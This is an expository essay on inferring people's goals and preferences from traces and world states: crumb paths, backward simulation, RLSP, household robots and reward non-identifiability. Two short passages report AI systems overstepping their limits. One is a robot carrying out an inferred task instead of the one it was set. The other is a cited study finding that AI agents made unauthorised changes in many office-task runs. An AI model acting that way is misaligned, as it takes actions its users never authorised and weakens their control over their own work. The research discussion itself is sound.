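Suppose the room has one door. The only direct path to A has 5 steps and the only direct path to B has 10, and both cross the crumbs. The path to C misses them. If the three goals start out equally likely, the probability that the visitor was going to A is

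$$\frac{1/5}{1/5 + 1/10} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which leaves 1/3 for B and nothing for C.

If we add a second door, the direct paths from it to A and C miss the crumbs. There are two equally short paths to B, each with 10 steps, and one of them crosses the crumbs.

| Door and goal | Chance that the path crosses the crumbs | Chance of a drop on that square if it does | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
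| Door 1 to A | 1 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Door 1 to B | 1 | 1/10 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Door 2 to A | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| Door 2 to B | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.05 | 14% |

The probability of A falls from 67 to 57 per cent, because the visitor may have come from somewhere that makes B the only explanation. If the observer learns that door 2 was locked that day, the probability of A returns to 67 per cent.

The preference for the shorter path depends on assuming that every visitor drops exactly one pile. If visitors had a 1 per cent chance of dropping a pile at each step, a single pile would be nearly as likely on the long path as on the short one. The probability of A in the room with one door would then be only 51 per cent. The case against C would still hold, because it requires only that the path to C misses the crumbs.

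### What people made of one pile

Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed 23 of these rooms to 40 people, who used sliders to rate how likely each goal and each door was. Across all ratings, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the average answer. The fit was about as good for the doors, which concern the past, as for the goals. People were also unsure in the same rooms where the model gave no clear answer. In one room, the crumbs made it clear that the visitor was going to C but left two doors possible. In another, they pointed to one door and ruled out B, but did not distinguish A from C.

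A simpler explanation, that people pick whichever goal is near the crumbs, only partly fits their answers. The researchers tested it with a statistical model that used the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors, along with the number of doors. The model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's answers, even though the researchers had fitted it to answers from the other rooms.

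That comparison makes the path model look somewhat better than it should. The researchers designed the rooms so that the nearest goal was not always the right one, and they trained the distance model only on the top-rated goal in each room, not on how strong the ratings were. A harder test would be to compare the path model with a rule that excludes any goal for which the crumbs are out of the way and treats the rest as equally likely. That rule would agree with the path model in many rooms. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people think about efficient routes, but weaker evidence that they weigh the routes by length.

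In a second experiment, another 40 people saw the same rooms and drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. On average, the path model assigned their drawings about 17,000 times the probability that a random-walk model did. Almost any direct path would produce a large ratio, so this result provides little evidence about the path model's details.

Each person drew one path per room, but across all the drawings, the share of paths that ended at each goal closely matched the confidence of the people in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.89 for goals and doors together. The researchers conclude that people do something like picking a path in proportion to its probability. In the one-door example, this would lead to about 27 of the 40 drawings ending at A and 13 at B, whereas all 40 would end at A if everyone drew the most probable path. The same pattern could also arise if each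 person drew their best guess and those guesses differed.

Real observers often know something about the visitor already. In a further experiment reported in Lopez-Brau (2023), *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, 160 people also saw which doors or goals the same visitor had chosen on nine earlier occasions. The model used those visits to set its prior, and its correlation with people's answers was 0.91. In the one-door example, if the earlier visits made B three times as likely as A before people saw the trace, the probability of A after seeing it would be 40 per cent instead of 67.

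### One visitor or two

If people explain a trace by imagining paths, they should be able to tell when one path isn't enough. In the third experiment, each room had two piles of crumbs, and 40 people judged whether one visitor or two had been there.

The model starts with even odds of one or two visitors. For one visitor, it adds up the probabilities of the paths that cross both piles, each divided by the path's length as before. For two visitors, it adds up the probabilities of the pairs of paths that could account for one pile each, each divided by the pair's combined length. If no direct path crosses both piles, there were almost certainly two visitors.

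Otherwise the answer depends on how much coincidence each explanation requires. Suppose every path in the room has 10 steps, a quarter of all journeys cross both piles, and the rest cross neither. The one-visitor explanation scores 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025. With two visitors, both must have taken a path that crosses both piles, so the score is 1/16 × 1/20, or about 0.003, and the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of one visitor. If instead only one journey in 40 crosses both piles, a quarter cross only the first, and a quarter cross only the second, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of two.

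People's answers matched the path model less closely here, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a model based on distances. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 15 rooms, and the path model's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.91. People and the path model disagreed most in rooms where the model rated one answer as probable but not certain. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that these rooms were hard because people had to weigh one set of imagined paths against another.

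The model's scoring may also be part of the reason, because dividing by the combined length gives a lone visitor a twofold advantage when all paths are equally long. That advantage would disappear if each pile had fallen at its own random point. The even prior was also a convenience, since in a busy corridor two visitors would be the better guess before anyone looked at the crumbs.

Two traces left by different people may not be independent, because one person may have copied the other. *Traces of Our Past*, a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), describes experiments in which adults and children judged whether one design was a copy of another. Identical designs were stronger evidence of copying when they were inefficient, since two people working separately could easily arrive at the same efficient design.

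### Tracing the paths backwards

A visitor could wander for any length of time, so the number of possible paths has no limit. To estimate the sum over them, Lopez-Brau and colleagues used *rejection sampling*, which simulates visitors walking from the doors to the goals and discards every path that misses the crumbs. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* that this took over 300,000 simulated paths per goal, in a room with two doors and fewer than 49 free squares. People judge such scenes quickly, so they probably don't imagine that many paths.

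Chandra and colleagues found a way to get similar answers from about 10 paths per goal. In their version, the observer sees a still picture of the agent partway through its journey. The calculation is the same as for crumbs, because the picture shows a place on the path but not where the path began or where it leads. For each possible goal, the program repeats these steps:

1. Start at the observed square and simulate the rest of the journey to the goal.
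2. Return to the observed square and step backwards in time, favouring earlier squares from which an agent with this goal would probably have moved here.
3. Correct for that favouritism. If the program picks a square with probability 0.8, but an agent there would have made the move with probability 0.4, it halves the weight of the path.
4. Before each further step back, toss a weighted coin to decide whether to stop. If the chance of carrying on is 3/4, multiply the weight of a path that carries on by 4/3, so that stopping early doesn't bias the average.
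5. When the path stops, multiply its weight by the probability that an agent would start there, correct for the chance of stopping at that point, and divide by the length of the whole path.

Every path now passes through the observed square, so the program wastes none of them. The idea comes from computer graphics. Most light from a lamp never reaches the camera, so programs that draw realistic scenes trace light backwards from the camera.

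Backward paths can still miss the right starting point when a large area contains few possible ones, for example if the agent is known to have set out from a red house somewhere in a city. The program can then also simulate journeys forwards from red houses and join the two kinds of path where they meet. Unlike a related method that infers a reward for a robot from a single state, the program doesn't need to be given the length of time the agent has been acting.

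The table gives the average error of each method when both use 10 paths. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and correct probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For example, an estimate of 50–50 when the correct probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 has an error of 0.17. Chandra and colleagues treated their own method's estimate from 1,000 paths as correct.

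| Task | Rejection sampling | Tracing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Room with two doors | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Room where the agent could start anywhere | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Room with locked doors, agent holding no key | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Letter blocks | 0.99 | 0.36 |

In the room with two doors, rejection sampling came fairly close with only 10 paths. Chandra and colleagues report that the new method needs 30,000 times fewer paths than earlier researchers used, but those researchers may have used far more than they had to. The new method's advantage is much clearer in the harder tasks. With the letter blocks, rejection sampling sometimes found no usable path even among 1,000, though the new method's error of 0.36 is not small.

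Chandra and colleagues compared the method's judgments with those of 200 participants on three kinds of task. In the first, an agent in a plain grid wanted one of three gems. In the second, locked doors stood between the agent and the gems, so an agent standing beside a green key probably wanted the gem that the key would help it reach. In the third, a fire alarm had interrupted someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and participants judged which word it was and which blocks the person had touched. The method's answers correlated strongly with the participants' on all three.

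The comparison left out some positions in the locked-door rooms where a sensible agent would have had no reason to be, because repeated questions about those positions had confused participants about the task. That was reasonable, but it means the results come from scenes in which the agent's behaviour made sense.

The same calculation can infer beliefs along with preferences. In one example, which Chandra and colleagues did not test on people, a hungry student lives on one side of a wall, near a Korean food truck. A picture shows the student beside the wall, heading back towards the Korean truck, while a Lebanese truck stands on the far side. From this one position, the program infers that the student went to look behind the wall, hoping for Mexican food, which isn't in the picture, and has now settled for Korean.

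### What the instructions supplied

Before they saw any crumbs, the people who judged them knew the three possible goals. The researchers had also told them that a visitor was equally likely to use any door and would go directly to one goal, which ruled out visitors who wander or run several errands.

Wandering is the less serious problem. Suppose that in the one-door example, a fifth of visitors wander and are equally likely to drop their crumbs on any of the 49 squares, while the rest go to A or B in equal numbers. Given where the crumbs fell, A is still twice as likely as B, and the probability that the visitor was a wanderer falls from 20 to about 3 per cent, because a wanderer would probably have dropped the crumbs somewhere else.

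A goal missing from the list does more damage. If visitors also like to look out of a window, and the path to it is as long as the path to A and also crosses the crumbs, then A and the window should each get 2/5 and B 1/5. An observer who doesn't know about the window will still give A 2/3. The crumbs won't reveal the mistake, because they are just where a visitor to A might have dropped them.

Knowing a visitor's goal is also less informative than knowing their preference. If each step reduces the visitor's utility by 1, a visitor who goes to B when A is five steps closer must value B at least 5 more than A. A visitor who goes to A may still value B more, by up to 5. The crumbs in the example leave a one-in-three chance that the visitor went to B, so they are weak evidence of which goal the visitor values more. Outside the experiment, distance should also affect the prior, because people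 with no strong preference tend to go to whatever is near.

Lopez-Brau points out that people could answer every question in the crumb experiments just by expecting the visitor to move efficiently, without thinking about what the visitor knew. He contrasts this with a burgled house where drawers and cupboards stand open throughout but only one valuable object is missing. The open drawers suggest that the thieves knew the object was in the house but not where it was.

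Even young children seem able to make inferences of this kind. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (*The Signature of All Things*, 2020) found that four- to six-year-olds could look at a still picture, such as one of a dresser with some drawers open, and infer what an unseen person had known.

The absence of a trace can also be evidence if the act would probably have left one. Someone who lifts an upturned cup full of rice will almost certainly spill some, but they can move a cup with a few large stones under it without leaving a trace. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that when children interpret the absence of evidence, they consider how hard it would have been to hide.

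### A person or an accident

The crumb model divides all of its probability among visitors, so it would still infer a door and a goal if a draught had blown the crumbs off a table. Outside the laboratory, an observer first has to decide whether anyone made the mark.

Order is one clue, and Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) found in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* that infants already connect it with agents. In the experiment, as Lopez-Brau describes it, 12-month-olds looked longer, a sign of surprise, when a plain ball seemed to have turned a messy pile of blocks into neat columns, but not when the ball had eyes.

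People could be relying on a learned association between tidiness and agents, or considering what else might have produced the order. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, distinguished these explanations using two musical staircases on which each stair played a note. A ball rolling down would play a descending scale on one staircase and a jumble on the other. A curtain hid the staircase while 60 adults heard notes and judged whether a rolling ball or a cartoon character called Fred had made them.

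| Notes heard | Staircase where a ball plays a scale | Staircase where a ball plays a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

*Average judgments from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).*

The same descending scale was evidence for Fred on one staircase and for the ball on the other. Even a jumble was evidence for Fred on the first staircase, because a ball could not have produced it. An ascending scale, which is both orderly and impossible for a ball, was no stronger evidence for Fred than the jumble. Orderliness therefore seems to have counted as evidence for Fred only when the ball couldn't explain it. Participants had to understand the mechanism to be included. Schachner and Kim excluded another 34 people, 24 of them for failing questions about which stairs played the highest and lowest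 notes.

*Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) modelled the same kind of judgment with a physics simulator. People saw a picture of up to three blocks in a cardboard box. The blocks might have fallen through a hole in the top, or someone might have reached in through an opening in the side. The program simulated 10,000 falls and measured how close they came to the arrangement in the picture. Its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the judgments of 160 people, according to Lopez-Brau's fuller account. The details of the physics made a small but consistent difference. For example, people more readily believed that blocks far from the hole had landed there by accident when the box was tall and the blocks were light, because the blocks could then bounce further.

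The program measures only how well an accident explains the scene. A full comparison also needs the chance that a person would have produced it, because nearly every exact arrangement of fallen blocks is improbable. Suppose the prior probability that somebody touched the blocks is 10 per cent, and falling would produce a particular stack one time in 1,000. If somebody who touched the blocks would build that stack one time in 20, the probability that somebody did rises to 85 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent if they would build it only one time in 1,000.

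Human work also tends to contain small errors, and people may be quick to notice them. In two experiments with 200 people each, Lopez-Brau asked participants to look for one slightly crooked tower of blocks among straight ones, or one straight tower among crooked ones. In the first, participants were faster and more accurate when looking for the crooked tower, averaging 0.83 seconds compared with 0.90 for the straight one. The advantage shrank when gaps between the blocks made them look less like towers. Lopez-Brau takes this as a sign that human-looking imperfections attract attention. But a crooked object in a tidy display may stand out for other reasons, and nobody asked the participants whether they thought a person had built the towers.

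A common mistake in reading traces is to see an agent where there is none. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a long-standing view that people are innately prone to this mistake, and may even credit supernatural agents with order in nature. On Schachner and Kim's account, observers make it whenever they don't know of a natural process that could have produced what they see.

Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for different predators, but according to research by Cheney and Seyfarth that Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite, they don't infer from a python's tracks that a snake is in the nearby bush. They also don't take a gazelle carcass in a tree as a sign of a leopard, even when they have previously seen leopards with such carcasses.

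## How a robot can read wishes from the state of a room

An intact object in a lived-in room can be evidence that the person living there has taken care not to break it, just as crumbs on a floor are evidence of something a visitor did. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it.

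People giving instructions say what they want changed, but they easily forget to mention the many more things that should stay as they are. Alice, however, has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still whole. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would have spared it, so she has probably been avoiding it. There is no such evidence about the carpet, because the carpet would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

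### How much an intact vase proves

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the vase was to survive if Alice didn't care about it. Suppose she crosses the room once by one of two routes, one of which would break the vase. Each step lowers her reward by 1, and β = 1. The table compares three cases, in which breaking the vase would lower her reward by 4, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 4.

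| Route that breaks the vase | Chance it survives if she would lose 4 | If she is indifferent | If she would gain 4 | Likelihood ratio, caring to indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps shorter than the other | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 7.4 |
| Equally long | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| 4 steps longer | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

In the top row, Alice took a detour around the vase, which is as strong a piece of evidence as the school's first crate. In the bottom row, she had no reason to go near the vase. The unbroken vase is still weak evidence against her wanting it broken, but we can't tell from it whether she cares.

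In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) briefly argue that if the user had wanted the vase broken, it would already be broken, so she probably wants it intact. This leaves out the possibility that she is indifferent, so the argument also needs the premise that an indifferent person would probably have broken the vase by now.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

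Shah and colleagues' algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), treats Alice's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether she is standing on a carpet. The weights are $\theta$. Alice started in some state $s_{-T}$, took $T$ steps, and left the room in the state $s_0$ that the robot finds. The likelihood of that state adds up every past $\tau$ that could have led to it, as in the crumb model:

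$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the chance that Alice takes each action, from the soft value equations, and $P$ is the chance that the action has the result it did. The program looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most probable, and to improve a guess it uses the gradient

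$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each simulated past contributes the adjustment that maximum-entropy IRL would make if that past were a real demonstration. The program weights each adjustment by how probable that past is, given the room and the current guess. When every action has only one possible outcome, the adjustment for each feature is its total along the simulated past minus the total the program predicted.

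In the vase example, every past that ends with an intact vase contains no breakages. At a starting weight of zero, the expected number of breakages in the three rows is 0.88, 0.50 and 0.018. The gradient is therefore −0.88, −0.50 and −0.018, which pushes the weight on broken vases down much more strongly in the first row than in the last. As with the corridor walks that never failed, no finite weight fits perfectly, so the size of the penalty depends on a prior. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the penalties are 0.77, 0.40 and 0.02.

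In a small grid world, the program can calculate the sum exactly by working forward one step at a time and keeping running totals for each state. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the full posterior over rewards, which would have shown where the robot's estimate was still uncertain, but found this slower and noisier.

### Adding the instruction back

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would usually stand still, because the algorithm has just found weights under which the room as it stands is about as good as possible. The robot therefore plans with a combined reward:

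$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the instruction and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The two parts pull against each other, since the first mostly favours leaving things alone and the second asks for a change.

Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, the balance between the two rewards, for every method they compared. Lindner and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to set $\lambda$, because the right value depends on the scales of the rewards. They could set it in the test rooms because they knew that following the instruction alone would go wrong.

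A seemingly more principled alternative is to treat the instruction as a prior for Alice's reward and update it on the state of the room. However, people usually give instructions because they want something to change, so the instruction is a poor guess at the reward that shaped the room before Alice gave it. The two methods performed similarly in tests, though the simple sum was perhaps slightly more robust.

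### Five rooms

The researchers built five small grid worlds and compared RLSP with three other policies. The first only follows the instruction. The second adds a penalty for any change in the room's features. The third, *relative reachability*, adds a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Room | Instruction only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
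|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Faraway vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases. It also inferred a slight preference for carpets, but only because the routes Alice might have taken usually crossed them.

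The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The penalty for change led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP inferred that Alice didn't want the train broken. It put no weight on the train's position, since the train would have been moving whatever she wanted.

In the apple room, the robot had no instructions. Alice began with an empty basket, and the robot found two apples in it. RLSP inferred that apples are good in baskets and bad on trees, and the robot continued the harvest. A method that only penalises changes can't produce this behaviour. But Shah and colleagues doubt that it is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

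The train in the battery room stops after ten steps without a new battery. The room started with two spare batteries and now has one, so Alice used an irreplaceable battery to keep the train running. The instruction mentions both the door and the train in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Neither penalty works in the hard version, because both treat using a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train running, but also that she dislikes batteries, because one missing battery and a running train fit both explanations.

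The researchers designed each of these rooms to bring out a particular property. The rooms illustrate how the method works, but they don't show how often it would succeed in real homes.

### The vase Alice never passed

In the last room, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but it stands on the robot's route to the purple door. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked over the vase. This case is the bottom row of the earlier table. The calculation is correct, because Alice's walk provided almost no evidence about the vase. The mistake was planning with that weight as if Alice were known not to care about the vase.

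The two penalty methods saved this vase without any information about Alice. Someone designing a real robot might therefore keep a modest general penalty for irreversible damage and let evidence from the room, such as the missing battery, override it. The robot could also ask Alice, as Shah and colleagues suggest for cases where the instruction conflicts with the inferred reward.

All of this assumed that the robot knew where Alice had started. When the researchers made every starting state equally likely, the robot avoided the faraway vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have broken the vase, so finding it intact now counted as evidence that she wanted to avoid breaking it. The result is better, but the reason is shaky, because if Alice really did start in the corner, the robot's penalty for breaking the vase is based on routes she never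 took.

In the other rooms, the uncertainty mostly weakened the inferences without changing what the robot did. The basket might already have held an apple or two, so Alice might have picked fewer and cared less about them. The spurious liking for carpets disappeared because many of the additional routes didn't cross a carpet.

### How long has she been here?

The program also needs $T$, the number of steps Alice has taken, as an input. If the assumed $T$ is too small, almost any goal could explain the few actions she had time for, and the robot learns little. If the assumed $T$ is too large, the effect depends on the kind of preference.

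The longer Alice has been in the room, the more strongly an intact object suggests that she cares about it. If she crossed the room 100 times and chose her route afresh each time, even the out-of-the-way vase in the table would be about six times as likely to survive if she cared as if she didn't. (If she chose once and then kept to the same route out of habit, the ratio would stay at 1.02.) However, an achievement suggests a weaker preference if she had longer to accomplish it. Collecting two apples in a few steps suggests that Alice is keen on apples, while collecting two in 100 steps suggests that she hardly wants them. Accordingly, when $T$ was set too high, RLSP still learned what the robot should avoid but became worse at learning to harvest.

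Inference also went wrong in the battery room, in an odder way. The train's remaining charge showed that it had received its battery two steps earlier. With $T = 100$, Alice must therefore have waited until the 98th step to put it in, which makes sense under hardly any reward.

Shah and colleagues report that RLSP with the wrong $T$ did no worse than a robot that only followed the instruction. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless call RLSP highly sensitive to $T$, which their own backward-tracing method doesn't need. RLSP also assumes that Alice has finished her plan by the time the robot observes the state, so a half-packed suitcase would be hard for it to interpret.

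### What a single state can't supply

RLSP needs three things from its designers that an observer with more data might be able to learn.

The program must know how the world works, including what happens when nobody acts. Otherwise it can't tell that Alice chose to have the apples in the basket but didn't choose the train's position. It can't learn how the world works from a single state, because one state doesn't show how things change.

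The designers also have to choose the features. Lindner and colleagues explain why a flexible neural network couldn't learn them on its own from a single state. The network could fit that state perfectly by giving it a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. For a robot with that reward, moving a cushion would be as bad as smashing a vase.

Finally, Alice has to be Boltzmann-rational with a known β. If she chose almost at random (β = 0.1), caring about a vase on one of two equally short routes would make it only 1.2 times as likely to survive. A robot can average out occasional mistakes over many demonstrations, but a single state might be the result of a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* establishes guarantees for some methods of inferring the preferences of people who are still learning to act well, and proves that other methods can have none. A newcomer's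 kitchen may contain both early mistakes and settled habits, and a robot that sees it only once can't tell which came first.

### Untouched, unwanted or out of reach

A piano that nobody has moved or scratched may be precious to its owner, or the owner may never think about it or may have lost the key. To tell which, an observer needs to know whether the piano was ever at risk and how much effort it would have taken to protect it. A path worn into the carpet that bends around the piano would be much better evidence than the piano's condition, because it would show that somebody repeatedly took the longer way.

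Lack of time causes the opposite mistake. Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose Bob values a tidy room at 3 and the time he would need to tidy it at 5. Leaving the mess shows only that he values tidiness at less than about 5. A robot that ignores the demands on Bob's time will conclude that he doesn't mind the mess, while one that includes them in its model could still conclude that he would welcome some help.

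A state can also suit people without anyone having arranged it. People want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there for them, so RLSP would not infer that they value it. Most rooms also have more than one occupant. Lindner and colleagues note that the state then results from several people, each constrained by the others, while the model treats it as the work of one person.

### Simulating the past in larger worlds

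RLSP could calculate its sum over pasts exactly only because the grid worlds were small. Lindner and colleagues' version, *Deep RLSP*, samples the pasts instead. One neural network learns to compress states into features. A second predicts the last action, and a third predicts the previous state from that action and the current state. Together, the last two let the program simulate backwards from the observed state. The program then simulates forwards from the end of each backward path, using its current guess at the reward, and adjusts the reward weights until the two sets of paths have similar features. It starts with pasts one step long and extends them to ten.

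With the original hand-made features, Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP in the grid rooms. The main tests used simulated bodies in a physics program. The researchers trained a policy to make a two-legged "cheetah" run, took one or more snapshots of it in motion, and gave Deep RLSP only those. From a single snapshot, Deep RLSP learned to run forwards and scored about 4,600, while the original policy scored 13,200. A much cruder method, which rewards states with features like those in the snapshot, scored about 6,500. For running backwards, the cruder method scored 12,400 and Deep RLSP scored 5,700.

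The snapshots included the speed of every joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already contained most of what running requires. Simulating the past helped more when the cheetah was balancing on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned a fairly good imitation of this from one snapshot, while the crude method produced nothing similar. The researchers had to judge this by watching videos.

So the sampling method works to some extent, but these tests provide little evidence about lived-in rooms. The snapshots came from an agent partway through demonstrating a skill, and the tests didn't require inferring what the agent was careful to avoid. Deep RLSP also still needed a simulator to run the world forwards. When the researchers replaced it with a learned model, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the real environment, and reconstructed pasts longer than ten steps accumulated too many errors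 to be useful.

### Tidying robots and office software

Recent work on household robots still infers an owner's wishes from how objects are arranged, but mostly without simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects in pictures of fridges, pantries and other furniture. Programs then had to put objects away as a given person would.

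The best program, ContextSortLM, used both the person's earlier arrangements and the current, partly filled one, and placed 59 per cent of objects where the person had. A program that used one earlier arrangement placed 44 per cent correctly, and one that used only the current state placed 37 per cent. Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that using both sources works better than using either alone. However, the two higher-scoring programs relied on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and the third did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sources. An older program that used both sources but no language model scored only 23 per cent.

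These programs treat an arrangement as a sample of someone's taste, without accounting for how much effort it took or how it came about. This makes accidents a problem. For example, a coffee mug that someone absent-mindedly left in the fridge can mislead ContextSortLM. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, therefore include rooms where some objects are already in the wrong place, and let the robot decide that an object doesn't belong on any of the furniture. They report early improvements over other methods, but a language model generated the rooms and their imaginary owners.

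Even a deliberate placement has several possible reasons. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four: practicality, habit, keeping similar things together, and common sense about where things belong. A mug beside the kettle fits all four, but if the space by the kettle is full, where to put a new teapot depends on which reason applies.

The original problem of unstated limits now affects software agents in practice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading AI models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was still 12.8 per cent in runs that achieved the requested goal, so checking only for success would have missed these changes. The risk was highest on ambiguous tasks, but the models also made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of runs on unambiguous ones.

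*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the same observation about lived-in places to measure how much an AI system could destroy. It compares the value people would get if nobody deployed the system with the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the paper's grid-world example, these values are 7.8 and 0. About 4.1 of the difference comes from the good state that past human activity has already produced, and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. A system that leaves people with 3.9 has removed half of the total. By this measure, a broken vase is a loss but far from a catastrophe. The measure also counts benefits that nobody worked for, such as the oxygen that RLSP would overlook.

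## One behaviour, opposite preferences when rationality is unknown

The school in the first section could learn from a crate of books because it assumed that its patron usually picks the better option. Suppose the patron usually picks the worse one, so that β = −1. For a patron who values the crate's arrival at 6 and pays 4 to send it, the chance of sending is now

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.12.$$

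A patron who values arrival at 2 would lose by sending the crate but, because this patron tends to choose the worse option, sends it with probability 0.88. Seeing the same crate sent at the same price now lowers the probability that the patron values arrival at 6 from 0.50 to 0.12.

More crates can't settle whether the patron values arrival at 2 or 6, because a contrary patron (β = −1) who values it at 2 sends crates exactly as often as a sensible patron (β = 1) who values it at 6. Suppose the school gives a 10 per cent chance to β = −1 and a 90 per cent chance to β = 1. One crate raises the probability of "6" to 0.80, two raise it to 0.89 and ten raise it to 0.90, where it stays. The school can learn from the crates that the patron is one of these two, but the choice between them depends entirely on what it believed beforehand about the patron's rationality.

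### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. The paper models a principal as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the principal's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner–reward pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

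Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, so that $p(R)=\pi$ for every $R$.

So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward. Watching an agent known to be rational in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity, but that doesn't help here because the observer in the theorem already knows what the principal would do in every possible situation.

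Some compatible pairs are easy to construct. Suppose a patron sends a crate whenever it costs 4 or less. The table gives three pairs that fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper who maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the rule whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything at all, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the rule says, 0 otherwise | Keep the patron to the rule |
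| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the rule says, 0 otherwise | Break the rule at every opportunity |

The third pair is the second with both signs reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. This works for any pair, including the true one. If a patron loves books and is fairly good at getting what they want, we could describe their behaviour just as accurately by saying that they hate books and are fairly good at getting what they don't want.

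### How much a wrong guess can cost

A helper who can't identify the reward might still hope to find a safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and others that limits this hope. Whatever policy $\pi$ the helper follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

$$\max_{R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

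The theorem again follows from not knowing the sign of the reward. The best policy under $-R$ is the worst one under $R$, so the helper's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies. At least one of these regrets must therefore be at least half the gap. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap gives the stated bound.

Suppose a helper has to paint a house red or blue, and the owner values one colour at 1 and the other at −1. Choosing either colour risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, half the maximum, whichever colour the owner likes, and no policy can guarantee a lower average.

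This is a worst-case result. It doesn't make the bad reward likely, and a helper with any reason to think people tend to pursue what they like can do better on average. In the NeurIPS referees' reports on *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer complained that this part of the paper added little to the work of Everitt and others. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the next step, about simplicity.

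### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer of human behaviour could do the same. They measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it.

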